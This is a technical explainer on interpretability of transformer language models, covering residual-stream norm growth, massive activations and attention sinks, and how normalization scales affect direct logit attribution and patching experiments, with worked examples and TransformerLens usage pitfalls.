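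How much a layer's output lengthens the stream also depends on the output's direction. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, an output pointing along it need only be 4.5% as long as the stream, but one at right angles to it must be about 30% as long. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs were much too short to explain the growth if they were uncorrelated with the stream, so they must partly point along it.

Heimersheim and Turner guess that training produces this pattern because deleting information is hard. To erase an earlier vector $v$, a later layer has to add $-v$, but its input is normalized, so it has no direct record of how long $v$ is in the stream. Writing new information at a slightly larger size is easier, and it makes the old information relatively fainter. Some models from the research group EleutherAI complicate this explanation, because their norms fall in some layers. Heimersheim and Turner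 suggest that these models predict the scale well enough to cancel old vectors.

More recent models grow too, but at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports these figures for the range of layers it analysed:

| Model | Total growth in norm | Growth factor per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4.3 | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 | 1.326 |

The per-layer factors can't be reliably extrapolated to a whole model. At 1.326 per layer, Qwen would reach its total of 4.4 in just over five of its 36 layers. Either the figures cover only part of the depth or a few fast-growing layers dominate the average. Either way, a single growth rate is a poor substitute for the scale recorded at each normalization.

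The placement of the normalizations also affects the growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs in models with 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters, measuring the variance of the stream after every layer on web text. One design, Peri-Norm, normalizes both each block's input and its output before the output is added to the stream. In these measurements, its variance grew more than the standard pre-norm design's. Another, LayerNorm Scaling, shrinks the normalized input more in deeper layers to restrain the growth. LayerRoPE itself weakens each block's input and learns to amplify its output. At 1.3 billion parameters, adding it to a pre-norm model gave a final variance 4 times that of the plain pre-norm model and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. Adding it to a Peri-Norm model raised the final variance by a factor of 94. The scale is the square root of the variance, so the corresponding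 factors for the scale are 2, about 3.7 and about 9.7.

Normalizing a block's output adds another scale to freeze, so a model that normalizes the input and output of each attention block and MLP has four scales per layer instead of two. Gemma-2 models, for example, normalize the combined output of all the heads in a layer before adding it to the residual stream. To split that output into heads, a researcher has to divide each head's output by the recorded scale of the combined output.

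### What growth does to attribution

An early component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, but the normalization scale that divides it keeps rising. If a component writes $c$ and the scale at layer $\ell$ is $s_\ell$, then layer $\ell$ receives $c/s_\ell$, apart from the fixed linear parts of the normalization. In GPT-2 XL, a vector written before layer 5 arrives at layer 41 at about a fifth of the size it had at layer 5, because the rest of the stream has grown while the vector itself has stayed the same.

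Freezing the scale separately at each normalization correctly accounts for the stream's growth, because each recorded scale already includes the growth up to that point. Errors come from comparing unnormalized vectors across layers. Suppose one head adds a vector of length 5 at layer 5, where the stream has length 50, and another adds a vector of length 12 at layer 41, where the stream has length 244. By raw length, the later head looks more than twice as important, but its vector is only 5% of the stream's length at the next normalization, compared with 10% for the earlier head's.

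The raw comparison is fine for direct contributions to the logits, because the shared final divisor cancels and the ratio stays 12 to 5. The appropriate divisor is always the one applied where the model uses the vectors.

The same care applies when tracking a feature across layers by the stream's projection onto the feature's direction. If the projection rises from 10 to 50 while the scale rises from 2 to 10, later layers receive the feature at the same strength as earlier ones. A plot of the raw projection would make it look five times stronger.

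In GPT-2 XL, later layers largely make up for the growth by writing larger vectors. This doesn't seem to hold everywhere. In their review of earlier work, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, cite measurements of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 by Csordás and colleagues in which layers in the second half contributed far less than those in the first. They also cite Sun and colleagues, who call a related problem the "curse of depth". A pre-norm block computes $x + F(\text{Norm}(x))$, whose derivative is

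$$I + F' J$$

where $F'$ is the derivative of the attention block or MLP, and $J$, the Jacobian of the normalization, contains the factor $1/s$. As $s$ grows, the second term shrinks unless the weights in $F$ grow to match. The block's derivative then approaches the identity matrix, so a deep layer passes small changes in the stream on almost untouched. An attribution that gives such a layer a small share may therefore be correct, whereas a small share for an early component at a late layer may only reflect the larger divisor.

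### Spread over tokens and prompts

At a single layer, the scale of ordinary tokens can be quite stable. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured norms in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 40 prompts that call for one-word answers. Averaged over layers, the norm's coefficient of variation was between 0.023 and 0.036.

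The scale varies little partly because the stream has many entries. When a vector's entries are independent and similarly distributed, large and small ones balance out, so its length varies little. For normally distributed entries, the coefficient of variation is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, or 0.011 for 4,096 entries. The coefficient was 2.3 times this value in the Llama 8B base model and 2.87 times in its instruction-tuned version. Guda also credits the normalization layers with constraining the norm, but in a pre-norm model they act only on copies of the stream, so they can't constrain its length directly.

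In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm of the last prompt token in seven models on ten collections of text. Norms in the Llama and Qwen models were fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers. In Gemma-2-9B they varied much more in most layers, and Aparin and Gaintseva think this is largely due to its output normalizations. Guda found little variation in two other Gemma models. The difference may come from the prompts, since Guda used 40 similar questions, and the norm would be expected to vary less across those than across ten kinds of text. A spread measured on one narrow set of prompts therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other text.

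In all seven models that Aparin and Gaintseva studied, the variation was smallest after the last block. This helps direct logit attribution, which uses only the final scale. First tokens had a distinct distribution of norms in the Llama and Qwen models, and they strongly affected the statistics when all positions were pooled. In most of the instruction-tuned models, norms were more stable over generated tokens than over prompt tokens.

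Variation between tokens does not harm a decomposition in which each token keeps its own recorded scale. If one token's stream is twice as long as another's, the same component output arrives at the next layer at half the size, and the frozen calculation reproduces this. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that a layer can match the length of the stream only on average across tokens, so its output is relatively weak for tokens with unusually long vectors and relatively strong for tokens with short ones. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that intermediate layers receive normalized inputs, so the forward computation depends much more on a vector's direction than on its length. Two tokens can therefore have very different scales and still be processed in nearly the same way.

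The average of $c/s$ over tokens is not the average of $c$ divided by the average of $s$. Even if $c$ and $s$ are unrelated, the average of $1/s$ exceeds one over the average of $s$ by a fraction roughly equal to the squared coefficient of variation of $s$. That is about 0.1% when the coefficient is 0.03 and 9% when it is 0.3. Dividing each token's contribution by its own scale before averaging avoids the problem.

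Comparisons between two prompts are more delicate. The difference between a component's frozen shares on prompts A and B is

$$\frac{u \cdot c_A}{s_A} - \frac{u \cdot c_B}{s_B} = \frac{u \cdot (c_A - c_B)}{s_A} + u \cdot c_B\left(\frac{1}{s_A} - \frac{1}{s_B}\right)$$

The second term can be nonzero even when the component's output is identical on both prompts. If $u \cdot c = 3$ on both and the scales are 2.5 and 2.75, the shares are 1.2 and about 1.09. Each share is correct for its own prompt, but the difference between them comes entirely from other parts of the stream, so it doesn't show that the component behaved differently.

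Dividing one run's vectors by another run's scale makes every contribution too large or too small by the factor $q$. Keeping the recorded scale after an intervention can cause the same error.

The spread over unrelated prompts gives a rough idea of how large $q$ might be. If two prompts' scales vary independently, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.03, their ratio will typically differ from 1 by about 4%, twice the change in Rushing and Nanda's example. Well-matched prompts often differ in only a word or two, so their ratio may be closer to 1, but a change of topic or sentence structure could move it further from 1.

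Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether a vector's norm alone is enough to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers given only the norm performed near chance, while those given only the direction did about as well as those given the full vector. For these concepts, then, the two sides of a contrast don't seem to have consistently different scales. This is somewhat reassuring for averages over many pairs, but it doesn't limit the ratio of scales within any one pair, so an experiment that depends on a few prompts still needs to check that ratio.

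### One constant for every token

Using a dataset-average scale gives the wrong size to any token whose own scale differs from the average. If only the final normalization uses the average, this error multiplies all of the token's logit contributions by the same factor. The contributions keep their order but no longer add up to the model's logits.

An error in scale at an earlier normalization also affects the layers after it. In an intact pre-norm model, making a token's stream 10% longer doesn't make the next layer's output any longer, so the excess shrinks relative to the stream as layers add to it. With a constant divisor, the longer stream gives the next layer a larger input, which can produce a larger output and maintain or increase the relative excess. So even if the scale varies little at each layer, using constants at all of them together may not work.

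Baroni and colleagues found that replacing all the normalizations at once broke GPT-2. They treated the normalization for attention as two, one for the queries and keys that determine where a head attends and one for the values it copies. In some training runs, however, they could remove the query and key normalizations in all layers together, and likewise those before the MLPs. They always had to remove the value normalizations one by one.

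A plausible reason is that wrongly sized queries and keys change only the attention pattern, so the head's output is still a weighted average of ordinary value vectors. A wrongly sized value changes the output directly, and so affects the residual stream of every token that attends to that position. These runs all involved further training, so they don't support putting an average scale into an unmodified model.

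The retraining also changed the streams, making their scales more uniform across tokens. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty for differences between tokens' scales at the final normalization, and this penalty fell quickly during training. An earlier version of the method without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models. The constant therefore worked after retraining partly because the scales varied less.

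Even then, rare inputs could greatly increase the loss. On The Pile, a large and varied text collection, the retrained GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original model. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a very small number of sequences caused nearly all of the increase in the average. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occurred in the retraining data, such as unusual control characters, the average was 2.40 for the retrained model and 2.37 for the original. They describe the retrained model as highly overconfident on the problem sequences. This would be expected if unfamiliar tokens produced very long vectors, since a constant divisor doesn't grow with a vector's length, but the loss figures alone don't establish that this was the cause.

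## Tokens with very large norms and attention sinks

In most language models, a few tokens have normalization scales many times larger than the rest, and the first token of a prompt is nearly always one of them. Its large norm comes from a few entries in its vector. In the middle layers, many attention heads put most of their attention on it, whatever the word is. A frozen scale still reproduces the model's output at such a token, but averages, comparisons and removals that include the token can be wrong by a large factor.

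### Where the outliers are

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call the oversized entries massive activations, loosely defined as those with magnitudes above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at their layer. In LLaMA2-13B they found two per prompt, always in the same two coordinates of the first token. In one measurement the magnitudes were 1,264 and 781, and the median was 0.4.

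These numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the scale. Vectors in LLaMA2-13B have 5,120 entries, so the two large ones alone give

$$\sqrt{\frac{1264^2 + 781^2}{5120}} \approx 20.8$$

If the other entries are roughly normally distributed, a median magnitude of 0.4 corresponds to a scale of about 0.6 for an ordinary token. The first token's scale is then about 35 times larger.

Models differ in which other tokens have massive activations. Sun and colleagues sorted the ones they examined into three groups:

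| Models | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, LLaMA2-13B, MPT | First token only |
| LLaMA2-7B | First token, and the first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | First token, delimiters such as periods and commas, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of" |

Baroni and colleagues also treated end-of-text markers, which separate documents in the training data, as a special case in GPT-2 because their normalization scales are consistently high. The vectors at these markers may have large norms without meeting the thresholds for massive activations.

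Whether a token develops massive activations depends much more on its position than on which token it is. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary item as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, over 98% of the items developed massive activations in that position, but they rarely did so later in a prompt.

### How a few coordinates become so large

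Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Each attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to the first token's normalized vector in every prompt. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), the early attention layers push the vector of almost any first token towards one direction, and one or two early MLPs produce an enormous output for vectors in that direction. This output appears in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B.

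The MLPs in these models can produce such outputs because they multiply two readings of the same input:

$$y = \sum_j \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot h)\,(p_j \cdot h)\,d_j$$

Here $h$ is the normalized input, $g_j$ and $p_j$ are the two sets of weights that neuron $j$ applies to it, and $d_j$ is the vector that the neuron writes. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. When one pattern dominates $h$, doubling its strength roughly quadruples the output.

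Sun and colleagues assumed that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged for these tokens, but Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this approximately true in only one of six models. They trace the massive activations to a single coordinate of $h$, which is number 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one prompt of random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 there, and none of its other coordinates reached 2 in magnitude. When Mao and colleagues gave the MLP random vectors, its output had massive activations if the vector's largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two other coordinates they tested.

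RMSNorm without learned weights gives every token the same length, but the weights can make some tokens longer than others. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token is much longer than other tokens after the pre-MLP normalization, because its large entries are in coordinates with large learned weights. They consider the MLP the main source of the massive activations and think the normalization controls their size.

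GPT-2 has ungated MLPs and adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the large coordinates in GPT-2 Small to the first layer's MLP acting on the vector for position 1. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's norm jumped most in layer 3, where attention raised it from about 500 to 3,600. So we can't assume the same component is responsible in every model, even within one family.

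Large values stay in the residual stream because later layers add much smaller amounts to those coordinates. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues (2026) studied, one or a few of the last blocks then add similar values with the opposite sign, which returns the vector to an ordinary size. A component with a very large output at the first token may therefore have almost no net effect on the final stream. Its frozen share at the final normalization can be large, but a late component has a share of similar size and opposite sign, so the two need to be read together.

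### From a large norm to an attention sink

In the LLaMA2-13B example, dividing the first token's vector by 20.8 reduces the two large entries to about 61 and 38, and a typical entry among the rest from 0.4 to 0.02. The large values vary by only about 1% from prompt to prompt, so the normalized vector is almost constant. The information about which word came first is still in the residual stream, but the next layer receives it at a tiny fraction of its usual strength.

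An attention head turns each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors. Because the first token's normalized vector is nearly constant, its key and value are nearly constant too, and the head can learn queries that match this key by default. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention from many heads, whatever its content.

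*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) defines a sink head as one that gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT-2 XL were sink heads. Gu and colleagues also found that the first token's keys and values in LLaMA3-8B were much shorter than average, even though its vector was long. The token's attention scores were high because its key pointed in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries.

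In GPT-2 Small, each attention head adds a constant vector to its queries, which contributes the same amount to a key's score whichever token is attending. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this amount is unusually high for the first position because the constant vector responds most to the coordinates that are large there. On average, later tokens gave 56.3% of their attention to the first position. This share fell to 25.1% when the constant vectors were removed, and to 1.7% when the first position's vector was instead replaced with the second's. Erasing the first word's embedding left it at 56.1%.

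*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sink lets a head do almost nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when it has nothing useful to move, the weight has to go somewhere harmless. The paper examines a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models expect at the start of every prompt. Of the value vectors plotted for that head, the marker's had the smallest norm and the apostrophe's had the largest.

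A sink's contribution can still matter. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same vector to every token's attention output, much like a bias term. When they set four massive activations to zero where they first appeared, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 5.47. The model's performance depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular prompt.

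Attention sinks don't require a huge norm, however. In 7-billion-parameter models trained by Sun and colleagues (2026), adding a second normalization after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sink heads only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm stayed at about 300 to 500 in all layers, yet the share of sink heads only fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. An ordinary scale at the first token therefore doesn't guarantee that its attention weights are informative.

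*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) offers an explanation, based on training, for why models learn large norms even if sinks can exist without them. When many tokens attend to the first one, their gradients add up there. At the normalization's output, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Backpropagation through RMSNorm divides the gradient by the scale, so a large scale keeps this buildup from reaching earlier layers. When Chen and colleagues weakened these gradients another way during training, the sinks remained but the massive activations shrank substantially. In attribution, a gradient at the first token can therefore look huge or ordinary depending on which side of the normalization we measure it.

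### What the frozen calculation misses

When the norm in GPT-2 Medium jumps from 500 to 3,600, everything else written at that position makes up a smaller share of the next layer's input. A vector of length 36, for example, goes from 7.2% of the stream's length to 1%, so its contribution to the next layer's normalized input is 7.2 times smaller. The frozen calculation gets this right because it uses the model's actual scale.

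Freezing the scale fails when we ask what would happen without the layer 3 attention output that caused the jump in norm. Removing that output brings the norm back to 500, so the next normalization divides everything that remains by a scale 7.2 times smaller. In the formula for the gap between the frozen share and the removal effect, the factor $s/s' - 1$ is 6.2. In Rushing and Nanda's example of a change big enough to matter, that factor was 0.02.

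Removing the attention output also changes the direction of the normalized vector, by 82 degrees if the output is at right angles to the rest of the stream. The next layer then receives a full-sized vector made of the first token's ordinary content instead of the usual fixed vector. A calculation with the recorded scale gives this vector's direction but only 14% of its size.

That difference can reverse a conclusion about attention. In the layers of LLaMA2-7B with massive activations, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that attention scores were mostly negative between ordinary tokens and slightly positive for the sink tokens. If we delete the massive activations but keep the recorded scale, the first token's key nearly vanishes and its score is close to zero. That is higher than most of the other scores, so the sink would appear to largely survive. If we recompute the scale, the token has a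 key of ordinary size and would probably have no special advantage in attention.

Replacing the large values with their averages is much safer, since it barely changes the scale, but the average must come from the same position in other prompts. Suppose a component writes a vector of length 3,500 at the first token and nothing elsewhere. The average of its output over all 512 positions of a prompt has a length of about 7. Using this average as the replacement would remove nearly the whole vector from the first token and add a vector of length 7 to each of the other 511.

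### Common errors and how they show up

Averages over all positions depend on prompt length. If ordinary tokens have a norm of 500 and the first has a norm of 3,600, the mean is 810 for a ten-token prompt and about 506 for a 512-token prompt. A mean that falls as prompts get longer while the median stays about the same suggests this problem. The distortion is larger for squared norms. In the ten-token prompt, the first token accounts for 85% of the total squared norm, so an analysis that minimizes squared error over raw vectors will mostly fit that token. Attributions averaged over positions have the same problem unless they are divided by each token's scale.

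Dividing every token by the same constant makes the first token too large and the others too small. With a constant of 810, the first token is 4.4 times its proper size and ordinary tokens are 62% of theirs. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it combines the errors in both. Ignoring any bias terms, an ordinary token's score for the first token becomes about 2.7 times its proper size, and its scores for other ordinary tokens shrink to 38% of theirs. A marked change in how much attention the first position receives, together with a jump in the model's loss, suggests that the constant is the cause.

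Patching between positions with very different norms can give misleading results. If a researcher copies the first token's whole vector into a later position, the massive activations go with it, and the later position may become a sink. In a similar experiment on GPT-2 Small, Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the positional part of the first MLP's output between positions 1 and 2, and average attention to position 1 fell from 56.3% to 3.5%. If an ordinary patching experiment shows a large effect that stays about the same when the patched vector comes from an unrelated prompt, this problem may be the cause. Copying a single component's output into a position with a huge norm instead seems to do nothing, because the next layer's normalization scales the output down so much.

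This mismatch can arise by accident when one prompt has an extra token at the start. In LLaMA2-7B, an extra period can also cause it. Only the first period or newline has massive activations, so adding an earlier period to one prompt should give the original token an ordinary norm in that prompt. The ratio of the two prompts' scales at that token would then be far from 1.

A sink's large attention weight or raw contribution is also easy to mistake for information. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on a first token with a value of length 0.5, and 20% on a name with a value of length 8. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.4 and the name contributes one of length 1.6, even though the first token gets most of the attention. Measuring the vectors that attention moves, as in norm-based analysis, catches this case but not a sink with a sizeable constant contribution. To detect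 that, we need to compare prompts. If the first token's contribution is nearly the same for unrelated texts, it works as a bias.

Large values can also exceed what the number format can hold. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes massive activations in Gemma-3 that were too large for the 16-bit format float16 and became infinite. Activations that fit can still overflow when squared, because the square of any entry above 256 exceeds the format's limit of about 65,500. A scale computed manually in float16 can then be infinite, which makes every contribution at that token zero. Computing the scale in 32-bit numbers avoids this, as long as the activations themselves haven't overflowed.

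### Handling these tokens

Dividing each token's contributions by that token's recorded scale before averaging corrects their sizes here too. But the first token's contributions still mean something different from those of other tokens, so it is best to report them separately.

Measuring each token's scale is a safer way to find outliers than using a fixed list of positions and punctuation marks. One simple rule is to flag any token whose scale is more than three times the median for that layer, then check the flagged tokens by eye. Baroni and colleagues used a fixed list when they trained GPT-2 towards more uniform scales. They excluded the first position and end-of-text tokens from the target average, but still applied the training penalty to those tokens. Their list works for GPT-2 but would miss the outlier periods and function words in Mistral-7B.

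For paired prompts, the most useful precaution is to start both with the same token. The first token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector is identical in both prompts at every layer and the ratio of its scales is 1, apart from rounding. If the model normally starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, both prompts should include it. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread to other tokens. Without the beginning-of-sequence token, the change spread much further and attention was more evenly distributed. Comparing a prompt that has this token with one that doesn't would mix the token's effect with the difference under study.

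Masking the outliers in a summary is usually harmless, but it can hide several things. The remaining contributions no longer add up to the logit because the sink's constant part is missing, so that part should appear as a separate entry, like the bias $\beta$. If the researcher also rescales the remaining attention weights to add up to 1, idle heads appear active. For example, a head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token has 5% left for the rest, which rescaling multiplies by 20. The mask also hides when a head switches on. In Gemma's apostrophe head, attention to the first token drops when the head detects its target, and masking that token hides the drop.

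When a prompt has no beginning-of-sequence token, the masked first position may hold a word that the experiment is about, such as the subject of the sentence. Later tokens can receive information from that word in the early layers, before the massive activations appear, and masking the first position at all layers would exclude that information. Putting the same neutral token at the start of both prompts avoids the problem in most models.

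## Direct logit attribution with the recorded scale

Direct logit attribution is the simplest use of a frozen scale. It computes each component's share of a logit with the scale held fixed. It involves only the final normalization, so one run of the model is enough.

### The procedure

For a model with LayerNorm, the calculation has six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save the final residual stream and its scale for the token at which the model makes the prediction of interest.
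2. Split the stream into component outputs: the embedding, the attention heads, and the MLPs or their neurons. Put the layers' own bias vectors in a separate entry.
3. Centre each output by subtracting the mean of its entries. RMSNorm models skip this step.
4. Divide each output by the recorded scale.
5. Multiply by the learned weights $\gamma$ and take the dot product with the token's unembedding column. For a logit difference, use the difference between the two tokens' columns.
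6. Add up the results, include $\beta \cdot U_w$ and the unembedding's own bias if it has one, and compare the sum with the model's logit.

Suppose a model has four entries per vector and two components, with outputs $(5,1,1,1)$ and $(1,5,1,1)$. The residual stream is their sum, $(6,6,2,2)$, which has a mean of 4 and a scale of 2. Centring the outputs gives $(3,-1,-1,-1)$ and $(-1,3,-1,-1)$. If the unembedding column is $(1,0,0,0)$ and the normalization has no learned weights, the components contribute $3/2 = 1.5$ and $-1/2 = -0.5$ to the logit. These sum to 1, the first entry of the normalized stream $(1,1,-1,-1)$. If the bias terms add 0.3, the model's logit is 1.3, and the contributions sum to it only if the 0.3 is included as a separate term.

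The comparison in the last step catches most mistakes. Here is what three common ones do to the example:

| Calculation | First component | Second component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A separate scale for each component | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| No centring | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Division by the scale twice | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

It is easy to give each component a separate scale by mistake, because passing each output through the model's own normalization layer does this. Every output then has the same length (before $\gamma$), so a head whose output is a hundred times shorter than another's can look just as strong. Skipping the centring is also a serious mistake, because it changes the sign of the second component.

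*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* says that the contributions it computes "approximately" reconstruct the correct token's logit. If the means and all the bias terms are accounted for, the match should be exact apart from rounding, so a larger gap usually means that a term is missing.

Some researchers leave the normalization out of their equations. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, does this for simplicity when he splits the logits into a head's direct effect and its effect through later layers. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also ignores the normalization, and splits each head's contribution by the token that the head attended to. Summing these pieces separately over two parts of the prompt shows how much each part contributed to the next token's logit.

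If the software has already folded the centring and $\gamma$ into the unembedding, leaving out the scale multiplies every contribution at a token by the same number, so the ratio between the two parts of the prompt is still right. But it distorts comparisons between prompts, because the same contribution looks 25% larger on a prompt with a scale of 2.5 than on one with a scale of 2. If the software hasn't folded in $\gamma$, even the ratio within one prompt can be wrong.

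### The functions in TransformerLens

TransformerLens is a Python library for studying the internals of language models. Its source code, published with test results as *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), has a function for nearly every step of direct logit attribution.

`run_with_cache` runs the model and saves its activations, including the normalization scales. `decompose_resid` splits the residual stream into the embedding and one output per attention layer and MLP, while `stack_head_results` returns the output of each head. `get_full_resid_decomposition` returns heads, neurons, embeddings and the accumulated biases together. `apply_ln_to_stack` centres each component and divides it by the recorded scale. `logit_attrs` calls `apply_ln_to_stack`, then takes the dot product of each result with the unembedding column, or with a difference of columns if the user supplies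 a second token.

The code has several traps:

- `logit_attrs` centres and divides but doesn't multiply by $\gamma$. The user has to load the model with `fold_ln=True`, which moves $\gamma$ into the unembedding and $\beta$ into the unembedding's bias. The sum of the attributions still lacks that bias, so the user must add it before comparing with the logit.
- The decomposition functions have an `apply_ln` option that also centres and divides. Switching it on and then calling `logit_attrs` divides by the scale twice.
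- `stack_head_results` omits the MLPs, the embeddings and the biases. Its `incl_remainder` option puts all of them in one extra entry, so that the parts add up again.
- `accumulated_resid` returns the whole stream at successive layers, so its entries overlap and don't sum to the final stream. It is meant for the logit lens, a technique that unembeds an intermediate stream as if it were the final one. A recomputed scale is right there, because each intermediate stream takes the place of the complete one.

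Neurons need a shortcut. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 of them, so storing a separate 768-entry output for each would take about 28 million numbers per token. But a neuron always writes in the same direction $w$ and only its activation $a$ varies. The library therefore combines the direction with the readout $u$ first, and computes the contribution as

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(w \cdot u - \bar{w} \sum_k u_k\right)$$

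where $\bar{w}$ is the mean of the entries of $w$. The part in brackets is one number per neuron, the same for every prompt.

Attributions that sum correctly can still be misread, as happens in an example in the library's documentation. The example runs a small model on "Why did the chicken cross the" and looks for the component that contributes most to " road". The attributions form a table of ten components by seven tokens, including the marker at the start of the prompt. The code finds the largest number in the whole table, then uses its position, counted row by row, to look up a name in the list of ten components. It prints `3_attn_out`, the sixth name on the list, but the sixth number in the table belongs to the embedding at the sixth token, "cross". Selecting the last token's column before looking for the maximum avoids the error.

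### The test on GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues found the error of about a half by testing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile. For each head, they calculated the direct logit attribution with the recorded scale and the direct effect with the scale recomputed after removing the head, both for the logit of the token that actually came next.

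They summarized the disagreement as a normalized mean absolute error:

$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_i |\text{attribution}_i - \text{direct effect}_i|}{\sum_i |\text{direct effect}_i|} \times 100\%$$

They repeated the test on a copy of the model with ordinary fine-tuning and on the copy whose LayerNorm they had removed:

| Model | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
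| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The zero error follows from the algebra, since a model with a constant divisor has no scale to recompute. It is still a useful check on the code, because mishandling the centring or the bias would probably have produced an error in this model too. The fine-tuned copy rules out the extra training as the reason for the zero. Its error was higher than the original's, but the intervals overlap so much that the increase may not mean anything.

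The intervals are surprisingly wide for averages over tens of millions of head-and-token pairs, possibly because the error differs a lot between heads. In their summary of the work, Baroni and colleagues plot the error separately for each head and describe the figure of about 50% as an average.

The 49% is an aggregate error, so individual attributions can be off by much more or much less. For example, one head might have a direct effect of 2.0 and an attribution of 2.1, and another a direct effect of 0.1 and an attribution of 1.0. The errors sum to 1.0 and the effects to 2.1, so the NMAE is 48%. The first attribution is off by 5%, while the second is ten times the direct effect.

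The work later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Its abstract includes the same claim that attribution becomes exact once LayerNorm is removed, and neither the abstract nor the slides give a different percentage for the original model.

### Why the error can reach a half

Let $F$ be the logit without its bias terms and $F'$ the same quantity after removing a component and recomputing the scale. The gap formula from the worked example then becomes

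$$\text{frozen share} - \text{removal effect} = F'\left(1 - \frac{s'}{s}\right)$$

The error is the logit that remains after the removal, multiplied by the fraction by which the scale shrank. If 10 units of logit remain and the scale shrank by 1%, the error is 0.1, which is about 3% of a direct effect of 3 but half of a direct effect of 0.2. Most of the 144 heads probably have little direct effect on any particular token, so a 49% average error doesn't require large changes in scale.

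Baroni and colleagues found that the error was not consistently proportional to the direct effect, so they divided one average by the other instead of averaging the ratios. The formula predicts this, because the error depends on what the other components contribute. Multiplying every attribution by a single factor, such as two thirds, would therefore not correct the results.

The remaining logit also includes any amount that all the logits share, which can make the error large without affecting the probabilities. Suppose that after a head's removal the correct token's logit is 88, the average logit over the vocabulary is 80, and the scale has shrunk by 1%. Suppose also that the head's frozen share is 0.5 for the correct token and zero for the average:

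| Quantity | Frozen share | Removal effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 0.5 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| Logit minus the average | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Removing the head raises the correct token's raw logit, but it also raises the average logit by 0.8, so the correct token loses 0.42 relative to the other tokens. The frozen share was close to this relative loss, which is what affects the probabilities.

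The usual remedy is to centre the unembedding by subtracting the average column from each column. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does this when it attributes a single token's logit, but not for logit differences, where the subtraction changes both logits equally and cancels.

Baroni and colleagues tested only the logit of the correct token, and they don't mention centring the unembedding matrix in their formulas. If they didn't centre it, part of the 49% may come from the shared amount, and a test on logit differences would probably give a smaller absolute error. This is inferred from the formula, not measured. The percentage error could still be high, because heads also tend to have smaller effects on the difference between two plausible tokens than on a raw logit. If removing a head leaves the two tokens exactly tied, the error is zero.

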